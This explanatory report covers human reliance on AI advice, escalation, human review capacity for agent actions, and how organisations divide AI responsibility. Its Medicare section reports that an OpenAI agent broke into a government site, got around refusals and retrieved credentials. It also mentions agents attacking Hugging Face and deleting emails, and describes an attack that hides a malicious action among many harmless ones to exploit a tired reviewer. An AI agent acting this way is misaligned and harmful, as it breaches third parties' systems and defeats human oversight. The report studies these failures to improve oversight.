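Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the system give reasons for its answer when the user's last trust rating was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when the rating was above 8. They tested each aid on doctors, on laypeople with a well-calibrated system and on laypeople with an overconfident one. The table shows the range of results across these settings. Each result covers only the moments when the aid appeared and is relative to people who received no such aid.

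| | Reasons for the answer, at low trust | Reasons against it, at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Error the aid was meant to reduce** | Underreliance down 13–31% | Overreliance down 10–23% |
| **Underreliance and overreliance added together** | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| **Accuracy of final decisions** | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

Showing the same explanations all the time was less useful. Constant supporting explanations even lowered the doctors' accuracy.

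Each aid pushes people either towards the system's answer or away from it. It seems to improve decisions because it appears when people are leaning too far the other way. An aid that appears at the right moments can therefore be useful without making users better at judging answers.

These estimates are rough because each group had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but an aid that changes trust also changes which later decisions count as "low trust", so the groups may not be fully comparable on those decisions. Some of the benefit may also have come from waiting, since users who saw a supporting explanation could not give a final answer for 15 seconds.

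A separate experiment, on laypeople only, tested pauses without explanations. Making people wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced errors and improved accuracy when trust was high. Showing "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice did not help when trust was low. The message was untrue, because the system did no extra reasoning.

The explanations also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old by current standards. When laypeople's trust was very low or very high, adapting the explanations raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8%. Underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. Everyone in this experiment had answered first, so answering first does not prevent overreliance by itself.

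This method would be hard to use in a product, because a product has no measure of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's past interactions, but their best estimates correlated with reported trust at only about 0.5. Their participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which users at work rarely do. Trust estimates could also be used to manipulate people, so Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users about the tracking.

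### Candidate answers and smaller tasks

The form of the help also matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the skin-condition study) compared two forms on the questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. In the other, the model split each question into smaller tasks, gave people the ones it was unsure about, and combined the results into a final answer.

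People who saw two candidate answers got 38.3% of the 122 test questions right, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the model alone. The difference between the people with help and the model was less than one question. Help raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points (about eight more right answers) on questions the model had answered correctly, and by 5.3 points (about four more) on those it had got wrong. The second gain could be due to chance. With numbers this small, the study can't show that people are unable to catch the model's errors this way, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from accepting the model's right answers.

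Candidate answers helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people one specific claim to look for in a long text. But people tended to favor the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right. On tedious questions, some people used the candidate answers as a shortcut instead of checking them.

Splitting the task into smaller ones raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required a search, but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. The 25-point gain is weak evidence about human judgement, because the model passed only 0.5% of the smaller tasks in that group to people. Most of that gain probably came from the model working through the questions in parts.

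The method did not help with questions about whether an AI system was being deceptive. The model broke down the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, without checking whether the other system was behaving suspiciously. An employee could have the same problem if an assistant splits a contract into dates, prices and notice periods, and nobody checks whether the deal makes sense.

Xu and colleagues suggest that seeing the model's answers causes overreliance. Their evidence is that the group with smaller tasks did not show the same gap between questions the model got right and those it got wrong. But the paper is inconsistent about whether that group also saw the model's answers, so the comparison can't show whether hiding the answers would help.

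Both methods also depend on sending the right questions to people. On the full set of 952 test questions, the best combination of people and AI scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

### Training and practice

Training should help if it teaches people which errors a system makes and how to find them. The trial by Qazi and colleagues can't show whether training helps, because all the physicians had taken the same course.

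The trivia tournaments offer some evidence that practice helps. Over successive rounds, the share of wrong answers on team questions fell from 28% to 18%. When the two AI systems disagreed, the share of cases in which teams chose the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0%. Teams could see which AI systems did well, so they had feedback to learn from.

However, the tournaments ended with knockout rounds, so some of the improvement may reflect weaker teams dropping out. The question themes also varied between games. Each session lasted about two hours, and Gor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell what would happen over weeks or months.

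A company could have staff practise finding errors planted in AI summaries, then tell them which ones they missed. To learn whether this works, it should compare them with colleagues who had no practice and test both groups again some weeks later. The test should include kinds of errors that the practice did not cover, because someone who has practised on wrong notice periods may still overlook a missing penalty clause. It should also include plenty of correct summaries. If a third of the practice summaries are wrong, staff may come to expect far more errors than the assistant makes and waste time rejecting good work.

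### Costs and lessons from product work

A ten-second pause costs about 8 pence when an employee's time is worth £30 an hour. An employee who handles 50 contracts a year, with one pause for each, would lose about eight minutes a year. A programmer who faced the same pause 200 times a day would lose more than half an hour a day, and might well look for a way to switch it off, as many users of Claude Code did with permission prompts.

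*Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) presents three design goals, derived from Microsoft's studies of what gets in the way of appropriate reliance. Users should understand what the system can do and what mistakes it makes, the design should signal when to verify an output, and verifying it should be easy. Microsoft's guide for product teams builds on these goals. A contract assistant could meet them by telling an employee that it sometimes misreads clauses that refer to other clauses, highlighting a notice period it is unsure about, and linking to page 31, where the contract states it.

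Before choosing an aid, product teams should ask what mistakes the system makes, how hard they are to spot, what harm they could do and which users are most at risk. Microsoft suggests imagining the news headline that would follow if users relied on a wrong output. It also points out that rare mistakes may be harder to detect, so a low error rate isn't enough to show that the risk is low.

Microsoft warns in both publications that aids can backfire and that teams have to test them on users. According to the research lessons presented at the Origen Workshop, features meant to reduce overreliance often don't work well. In its guide, Microsoft recommends measuring how accurately users complete a task, how long they take and how satisfied they are. Satisfaction is the least informative of these measures, since people in the study by Naveed and Fain gave the most accurate assistant lower ratings.

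Task accuracy can mislead too if the test contains only wrong outputs, because an aid that makes users reject everything would get a perfect score. Suppose a developer tests two aids on 1,000 summaries, of which 20 are wrong. Users given a general warning catch 12 of the errors but reject 200 correct summaries, while users given a link to the relevant clause catch 10 and reject 20 correct ones. If rereading a contract costs £20, the warning's 180 extra rejections of correct summaries waste £3,600, and it catches two more errors. The link is therefore the better aid if an error costs less than £1,800, but the warning would be worth the extra cost for the employee's £5,000 contracts.

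## When do users escalate a problem, and does it help?

A link to page 31 won't help the employee if she reads the renewal clause and still can't tell what it means, perhaps because a later amendment seems to contradict it. She can refer the question to the company's lawyer herself, or the software can do it by holding back any uncertain summary until the lawyer has seen it. If the assistant keeps misreading the same kind of clause, the company can also report the fault to the developer, or to an authority if the fault is dangerous.

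One escalation route can't replace another. The lawyer corrects the assistant's misreading of one contract, but the assistant may misread the next one unless somebody tells the developer. The developer can't tell the employee by Friday whether to cancel this contract.

### What escalation needs

Users escalate a problem only if they notice it and think it is worth reporting. Hospitals struggle with this despite long experience of incident reporting. The US health department's inspector general estimated in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) that staff had reported only 14% of the events that harmed a sample of patients. Staff hadn't considered most of the others reportable.

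AI companies have a similar problem in deciding what to report and to whom. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes how OpenAI handled two incidents in 2026. OpenAI treated its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a security incident, but it treated a separate episode involving a wiki as another case of misalignment, in which an AI system acts in ways people did not intend. OpenAI says nobody in AI has a clear standard for reporting misalignment, although The Next Web points out that the company has signed an EU code of practice.

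The person who notices a problem also needs the power to stop the work. If the employee's agent sends a cancellation notice before the lawyer replies, the reply comes too late. Many airlines let either pilot call off a landing, so a worried first officer doesn't have to persuade the captain. Summer Yue had the authority to stop the agent that was deleting her emails, but she couldn't do it from her phone.

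People are less likely to report a problem if they expect blame for a delay, a false alarm or their own mistake. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976. It removes names from reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI asks staff to raise safety concerns that ordinary discussion hasn't resolved, and counts isolating someone for doing so as retaliation. The policy doesn't show whether staff feel safe using it.

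A manager can't judge safety by counting reports, because people who are afraid report fewer problems. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found that hospital units with better leadership and teamwork had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to talk about them. She studied only eight units, but the result suggests that a department that never escalates problems may still have them.

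The employee also needs an answer. Without one, she has to wait or guess, and she may not bother to ask next time. The lawyer's reply may be her only feedback on the assistant, and without it she may never learn to distrust a bad assistant.

### Do users ask for help?

The main experiments on reliance provide little evidence about how often users escalate. Shaw and Nave recorded whether people followed an assistant's answer, and Yan recorded whether people approved an agent's action, but neither study measured how often people would have asked an expert. These studies therefore can't show whether people refer the right outputs to an expert, or whether the expert then catches the errors.

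The closest evidence comes from Marcoccia and colleagues, who found that people were much less willing to leave film questions unanswered when they had the assistant. People who think they know the answer have no reason to ask a colleague, so AI advice might also make people less likely to escalate. But declining to answer a film question has no downside and takes no one else's time, so this is only a guess about behaviour at work.

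A company could find out by planting errors in its staff's summaries, as with the 50 wrong notice periods. Suppose staff send the lawyer ten of the 50 and he catches nine. Escalation has caught 18% of the errors, and its main weakness is that staff send him too few of them. If they send him 40 and he still catches only nine, the main weakness is his review. The company should also count how many correct summaries staff send him, because those take up his time.

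### Why more referrals can catch fewer errors

Suppose an AI system summarises 500 contracts a month and gets ten wrong. It refers its lowest-confidence summaries to the lawyer, who has ten hours a month to review them. If it refers more summaries, he sees more of the errors but has less time for each summary. The table compares three policies, using invented figures.

| | Refer 20 | Refer 50 | Refer 200 |
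|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors that reach the lawyer** | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| **Time for each summary** | 30 minutes | 12 minutes | 3 minutes |
| **Share of those errors he catches** | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| **Errors caught** | 5.4 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

When the system refers 200 summaries, the lawyer sees nine of the ten errors, but he has only three minutes per summary and catches fewer errors than when it refers 20. He would have to catch 71% of the nine to match the 6.4 he catches when it refers 50. Making each referral easier to judge could help more than changing the number of referrals. If the system quoted the doubtful clause, and he could then catch 80% of the nine errors at three minutes per summary, he would catch 7.2.

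Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes human attention as a limited budget for overseeing coding agents. Suppose one guard, the software that decides which of an agent's actions need human approval, refers five actions a day, and another refers 500. The second guard may be less safe, although most people would expect the opposite. A reviewer can read five requests carefully, but by the three-hundredth harmless request may be approving everything out of habit, including a dangerous action late in the day.

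Turan simulated this with 125 agent actions, chosen to include many that are hard to judge. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests. After that, its chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. When the guard referred every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Referring 64% of actions gave the best result, with 42% of the dangerous ones getting through. When the reviewer stayed reliable for 50 requests, the best policy was to refer 72% of actions. That let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the guard referred everything.

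As the paper acknowledges, these results follow from the fatigue that Turan assumed, so they aren't evidence about real reviewers. They also don't support cutting referrals from 500 to five. The best policies still referred most actions, probably because Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking. In ordinary work, where dangerous actions are much rarer, the best share to refer could be far lower.

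The simulated reviewer also made no mistakes when fresh. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands even early in a session, so sending people like them fewer requests would not prevent most of these mistaken approvals.

An attacker can exploit a reviewer's limits by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a guard referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, this attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard referred only 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. After that, the reviewer began to tire with this guard too, so being more selective made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

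Even a reviewer who never tires can fall behind. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models experts whose referred cases wait in a queue, so the downside of referring another case depends on how many are already waiting. If the lawyer can review 10 contracts a day and receives 12, he will have a backlog of 40 after 20 working days. A new question will then wait four days for an answer, which is too late for a contract that renews in three days.

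### How AI systems learn when to refer a case

Research on "learning to defer" studies how an AI system can learn which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, give the standard objective. If g is the probability that the AI system decides a case, the expected error on that case is:

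**g × P(AI is wrong) + (1 − g) × P(person is wrong)**

Training adjusts the rule to minimize the average of this quantity over past cases. If the person's time costs nothing, the system should refer a case whenever she is more likely to be right than it is. Otherwise, her advantage has to be large enough to justify the cost of her time, as in the cost rule for asking the lawyer.

A system that refers cases just because it is unsure can therefore cause more errors. If it has a 60% chance of being right about an obscure clause and the lawyer has only 55%, it should keep the case. On a common clause, it may be right 90% of the time and the lawyer 99%, so referring 100 such cases would prevent about nine errors.

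In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians were right less often than the AI system. They could have corrected some of its errors, but referring cases to them at random would have lowered accuracy. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that a model's confidence can be a poor guide to which cases to refer, which makes the right ones difficult to find.

The rule also depends on the person's accuracy staying the same. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most studies pair one model with one person and learn the rule from records of past decisions. If an employee's skill has declined since then, a system with the old rule will keep sending her cases she can no longer judge. New data may not correct the rule. In the setting of *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the system learns the right answer only for cases it refers, once an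 expert has reviewed them. If it wrongly stops referring one type of clause, it won't get the answers that would reveal the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues built a system that tracks how many cases a person has handled in a session. They tested it on image classification with simulated experts who improve as they warm up and then tire. One expert starts at 80% accuracy, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%. If the AI system has a 75% chance of being right about an image, it should refer the image when this expert is at peak accuracy but classify the image itself once the expert is exhausted. Each referral also tires the expert, so the system may classify a moderately hard image itself to keep the expert fresh for a harder one later.

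This system was more accurate than earlier methods that referred the same share of cases. But the simulated experts' accuracy depended only on how many cases they had handled, so they were as likely to misjudge an easy image as a hard one. Real people's accuracy varies from case to case, and a company would have to measure how quickly its own staff tire. Zhang and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, compared with a typical 50, which suggests a danger but doesn't show how accuracy changes as workload rises.

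### The Medicare portal: 84 days to send an email

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model without all the safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research government spending on medicines. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the site refused some of the agent's requests and the agent got around the refusals. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", and the delay in reporting the breach caused more concern.

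Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from government documents released on 23 November. It dates the break-in to the early hours of 19 June in Australia (18 June in California).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| **By 12 August** | OpenAI's security team documents the break-in | 55 |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site | 84 |
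| **11 September** | The agency's security staff see the email | 85 |
| **15 September** | They confirm the weakness and take the site offline | 89 |
| **19 September** | The prime minister's office learns of the break-in | 93 |

The site went offline 89 days after the break-in, and up to 55 of those days passed before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. It found out while reviewing billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack, a review it said was costing more than $500,000 a day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's inquiry would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the break-in. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled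 over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The next 29 days are harder to defend. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent them "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to know more before contacting anyone, but had learned that it was better to warn people early with partial information.

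The delayed warning was also inaccurate. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Officials repeated this claim in a briefing for the responsible minister. OpenAI later said the agent had retrieved credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI apologised for both the break-in and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

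OpenAI had also sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff checked that inbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. They saw the message on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began checking the claim on Monday. They confirmed the weakness on Tuesday and took the site offline the same day. The prime minister's office heard four days later, but telling it sooner wouldn't have closed the weakness any faster.

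Companies also have a reason to delay publishing details of a weakness that others could still exploit. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six reports that didn't include the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware explains that incidents affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track". The risk of exploitation can justify a delay in telling the public, but the website's owner needs to know immediately to fix the problem.

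Reporting every suspicion early would also have a drawback. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. If several developers messaged Services Australia about every unusual request to its websites, its staff would have the same problem as the reviewer with 500 prompts. A short notice to a named security contact, covering what the developer knows and what it is still checking, would take less of their attention than a stream of vague alerts. The developer could send the full account later.

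On 10 November, the Australian government announced that it would require AI companies to report such incidents immediately, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. Mint's *How Australia Plans To Regulate AI Amid Global Safety Concerns* reports that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, much as pilots can in the US. The government has not yet announced the deadline for reporting.

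## How do organisations divide responsibility for adoption and for safety?

In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team knew about the break-in but couldn't take the website offline, and the agency that could didn't know about it. Something similar can happen within a single company, where one person sets a target for using AI, another chooses the settings, and the employee who notices a problem may not be able to change either.

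### Who decides what

Suppose the employee's company tells staff to use the contract assistant for at least 90% of supplier contracts. Several people then influence whether she catches the wrong notice period:

| Who | What they decide | How it affects her |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders** | Targets and budgets | Whether the company rewards her for speed, accuracy or both |
| **The team that buys and configures the assistant** | The product and its settings | Whether the summary links to page 31 |
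| **Risk and security staff** | Which data and actions are off limits | Whether an agent can send a notice without her approval |
| **Her line manager** | Workload and deadlines | Whether she has time to check the clause or ask the lawyer |
| **The employee** | Whether to accept, check, override or escalate | She signs off the result |

The reviewer decides last, after others have settled how much time and information she has. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach a reviewer as well as on her competence. It recommends that developers and deployers record who has to justify an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action.

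The employer also influences how freely people can override a system. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) compares workers' accounts of AI in healthcare, finance and management. Clinicians treated evaluating and overriding the system's suggestions as a normal part of their job. In the management cases, the employer expected staff to follow the output and to justify any departure from it. A recommendation can therefore be close to an order even if the software lets staff override it.

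### Three ways to organise the work

Some companies give the main decisions to a central AI office. The best reason to do this is that the office can see patterns that individual departments miss. If 12 departments each find two contract amendments that the AI misread in a year, none of them may suspect a general fault, but an office that receives all 24 reports probably will. It can then change the settings for everyone and press the developer to fix the fault. But the office is further from the work, so it may not know that a missed notice period costs £5,000. If it takes three months to approve a tool, staff may also use their own accounts in the meantime.

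A second option is to make each business unit responsible for its own AI. A purchasing department, for example, knows which contract clauses matter and sees the consequences of mistakes, so it can adapt the checks to the work. But the same manager is responsible for both output and safety, and output is easier to measure. Uber's self-driving unit shows how this can fail. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the unit had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg.

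Banks and many other large firms use a third arrangement, the three lines of defence. The people who do the work are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance specialists set limits for those people and challenge their decisions, and internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs. This lets somebody outside the business unit object without missing a sales or output target. However, each line can come to rely on the others. In 2013, after the financial crisis, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" in banks. It found that responsibilities had become blurred and that risk staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making money.

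Companies can combine these arrangements. In a survey published in March 2025, the consultancy McKinsey, which sells advice on AI, found that companies often centralised AI risk and compliance but split adoption work between a central team and business units. Respondents said that, on average, two leaders shared responsibility for AI governance. Sharing can work if one leader promotes use and the other can stop it, but it recreates the banks' problem if each assumes the other is watching for errors.

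No study compares how many AI errors get through under each arrangement. For the contract assistant, the purchasing department could sensibly decide how to check summaries, while a central team tracks faults across departments and limits what agents may do. Someone who isn't responsible for meeting the 90% usage target should be able to suspend the tool.

### Policies and what staff do

A company's formal arrangement may be a poor guide to how its staff use AI. Nicole Gillespie, Steve Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive information into free public tools. About two thirds had relied on an output without checking its accuracy, and 56%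 had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

Only 47% reported any AI training, and 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which sells AI services, collaborated on the survey. The answers are self-reports, and relying on an unchecked output once is different from doing it every day. Still, a central office that counts only approved tools would miss much of this use.

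Banning unapproved tools without offering an alternative may just teach people to hide them, along with any mistakes the tools make.

### Rewarding use while asking for care

Leaders have reasons to set usage targets. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people may abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when their own judgement is worse. People may also need practice before a tool saves them time. A target can keep them using it through the first awkward weeks.

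Some employers go further. He, Agarwal and colleagues note that Shopify made effective AI use a basic expectation of every employee and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools.

A usage target doesn't measure how well employees use AI. If a company's target is for employees to use an AI assistant's summaries for 90% of contracts, an employee who accepts all 100 summaries meets it. An employee who doesn't use the assistant for 15 unusually complicated contracts misses it, even if those are the contracts the assistant gets wrong. A company that wants employees both to use AI and to use it carefully has to measure both. One way to measure care is to plant errors in the summaries and check whether employees catch them.

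Speed targets have a similar effect. Tech Policy Press argues in a commentary that productivity targets and lack of time lead people to accept AI outputs routinely instead of scrutinising them, especially after repeated exposure to helpful outputs. A manager who regularly praises the fastest team signals to staff that speed matters more than careful review, even if the AI policy says otherwise.

### What happened when a company tried to double its output

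*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the product.

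The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate that using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

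The number of pull requests across the whole company more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Applied to the growth in volume, those percentages give roughly these numbers:

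| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pull requests** | 100 | 310 |
| **Reviewed by a person who commented** | 39 | 65 |
| **Reviewed by a person without comment** | 50 | 146 |
| **No human review** | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests in total than before, but the number that received no human review rose about ninefold. The company used an AI tool to fill the gap, and the share of pull requests it reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

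The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a close reading that found nothing wrong, but the pattern is what one would expect if reviewers had run out of time for closer review.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow merged AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss faults that surface later, such as security weaknesses or code that nobody understands well enough to change. The company may have lost little by replacing some human review if the AI reviewers were effective, but the study didn't test how many errors either kind of reviewer caught.

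The study also can't show that the mandate caused the decline in review. Output barely changed when the technology chief announced the mandate, but it rose as each developer began using AI and then used it more. The review figures are a before-and-after comparison at one company, which did not limit spending on AI tools. A company without a formal mandate could face the same shortage of reviewers if its staff adopted the tools as eagerly.

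Public code shows a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects at 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, a rate that hardly changed from early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of the gap.

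Among people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before these agents were in use, so part of the difference between them and other people reflects who they are or where they work.

More code can also lead teams to hand reviewing over to AI. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most of the reviewers surveyed reported a higher volume of pull requests and low-effort AI submissions from newcomers. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that growing volume may push developers to use AI for review. They most often used it to understand a change or guide their own review (79%), while between 13% and 23% let it generate review comments autonomously. Someone who uses AI to understand a change is still reviewing it, although the AI that wrote the code and the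 AI that helps review it may miss the same errors.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how closely, alongside targets for output. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. Otherwise, busy reviewers make that decision case by case.

### From 50 decisions a day to 500

Time pressure is greater in jobs with a daily quota. In an opinion article for Business Today, a partner in KPMG India's data and AI practice describes a team that reviewed 50 decisions a day and may soon face 500. If one reviewer handles them all in an eight-hour day without breaks, the time for each falls from 9.6 minutes to 58 seconds.

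Suppose 2% of the decisions are wrong. At 50 decisions a day, the reviewer has nearly ten minutes for each and sees an average of one error a day. If she catches 80% of the errors, she misses about one every five days. At 500 decisions a day, she has less than a minute for each and sees about ten errors a day. If she catches only 20% of them, she misses eight a day, which is 40 times as many as before for ten times as many decisions.

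Keeping the original 9.6 minutes would take nine more reviewers. At £30 an hour, they would cost £2,160 a day and prevent six more errors, so hiring them makes sense if the average error costs more than £360. If mistakes are on the scale of our £5,000 contract, the company should hire the reviewers or process fewer contracts. If mistakes cost £20 to fix, it can accept them, provided that it doesn't pass the cost on to customers.

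A quota also discourages a reviewer from raising doubts. At 58 seconds per decision, a ten-minute conversation with the lawyer takes as long as ten decisions. Her manager will see that she is ten short at the end of the day but may never see the error she prevented. If he wants her to escalate problems, he has to lower her quota to allow for the time it takes.

### Responsibility without authority

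When something goes wrong, the person who signed off is the easiest to identify. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails, which protects the reputation of the system and the people behind it.

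Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with the filter whose blockage started the accident. The first news reports still focused on human error.

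Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to blaming only them, because the control room's designers and the plant's managers had also influenced what the operators could see and do.

*Behind Human Error*, a 1994 book by David Woods and colleagues, describes how the US nuclear regulator responded to the accident by pushing power companies to write more detailed procedures and make operators follow them exactly. No procedure covers every situation, so operators could be wrong whether they followed an inadequate procedure or departed from it. The book calls this a double bind, because the company holds people responsible for the outcome without giving them authority over how they do the work.

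An AI policy can create the same bind if it requires staff to verify every AI output while their manager expects 500 decisions a day. An employee can't do both, so most days she meets the quota and nobody objects. When an error gets through, the company can point to the rule she broke. SBAM, a small-business association in Michigan, summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article about a related burden, where employers expect staff to defend AI decisions they neither made nor fully understand.

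The bind can also discourage people from overriding a system when they should. Suppose the employee expects blame as bad for her as losing £1,000 if she wrongly overrides the assistant, but only £300 if she wrongly follows it, because then she can say that she followed the system. She benefits from overriding it only if she is more than 77% sure that it is wrong. If both mistakes cost the company the same, it would want her to override whenever she is more than 50% sure.

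If managers question only the people who disagree with the system, people will learn to agree with it. As a remedy, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests examining accepted outputs as well as overrides.

How much blame the last person deserves depends on the case. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests asking whether that person could practically have acted differently and whether they understood the situation well enough. The Three Mile Island operators had a strong defence on the question of understanding. The Uber operator's defence was weaker, because she could have watched the road. Holding her partly responsible doesn't excuse Uber, which had decided to put one operator in each car instead of two and to switch off the Volvo's emergency braking. Arizona prosecutors declined to charge Uber in 2019, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment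 in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Does personal accountability make people check?

A manager might reply that people will check more carefully if they know they will be held responsible for mistakes. Under the checking rule, accountability increases the employee's own loss from a wrong output, so she has more reason to open the contract.

Some experiments support this. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites a flight-simulation study in which making people responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. A commentary from the US research organisation RAND, *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), cites similar evidence. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an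 aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

A less encouraging result comes from Kupfer and colleagues, who asked people to choose job applicants using an AI dashboard that could make mistakes. They told one group that they were responsible for the decision, warned another about possible system errors and gave a third only general information. The warning led people to check more, but telling them they were responsible did not. People who checked more also tended to choose better applicants, though this is a correlation, and the warned group's clearest gain was in how it rated the quality of its own decisions.

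Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a flight simulator and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This may be because conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more, so a company can't assume that telling staff they are accountable would have the same benefit.

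These studies used different tasks and different kinds of accountability, so they don't give a single answer. Being told "you are responsible" may matter less than expecting to explain a decision to someone who will examine it. The pilots may also have taken their responsibilities seriously already, which would have left the experiment less room to change their behaviour. Accountability helps only if people know what to look for and have time to look.

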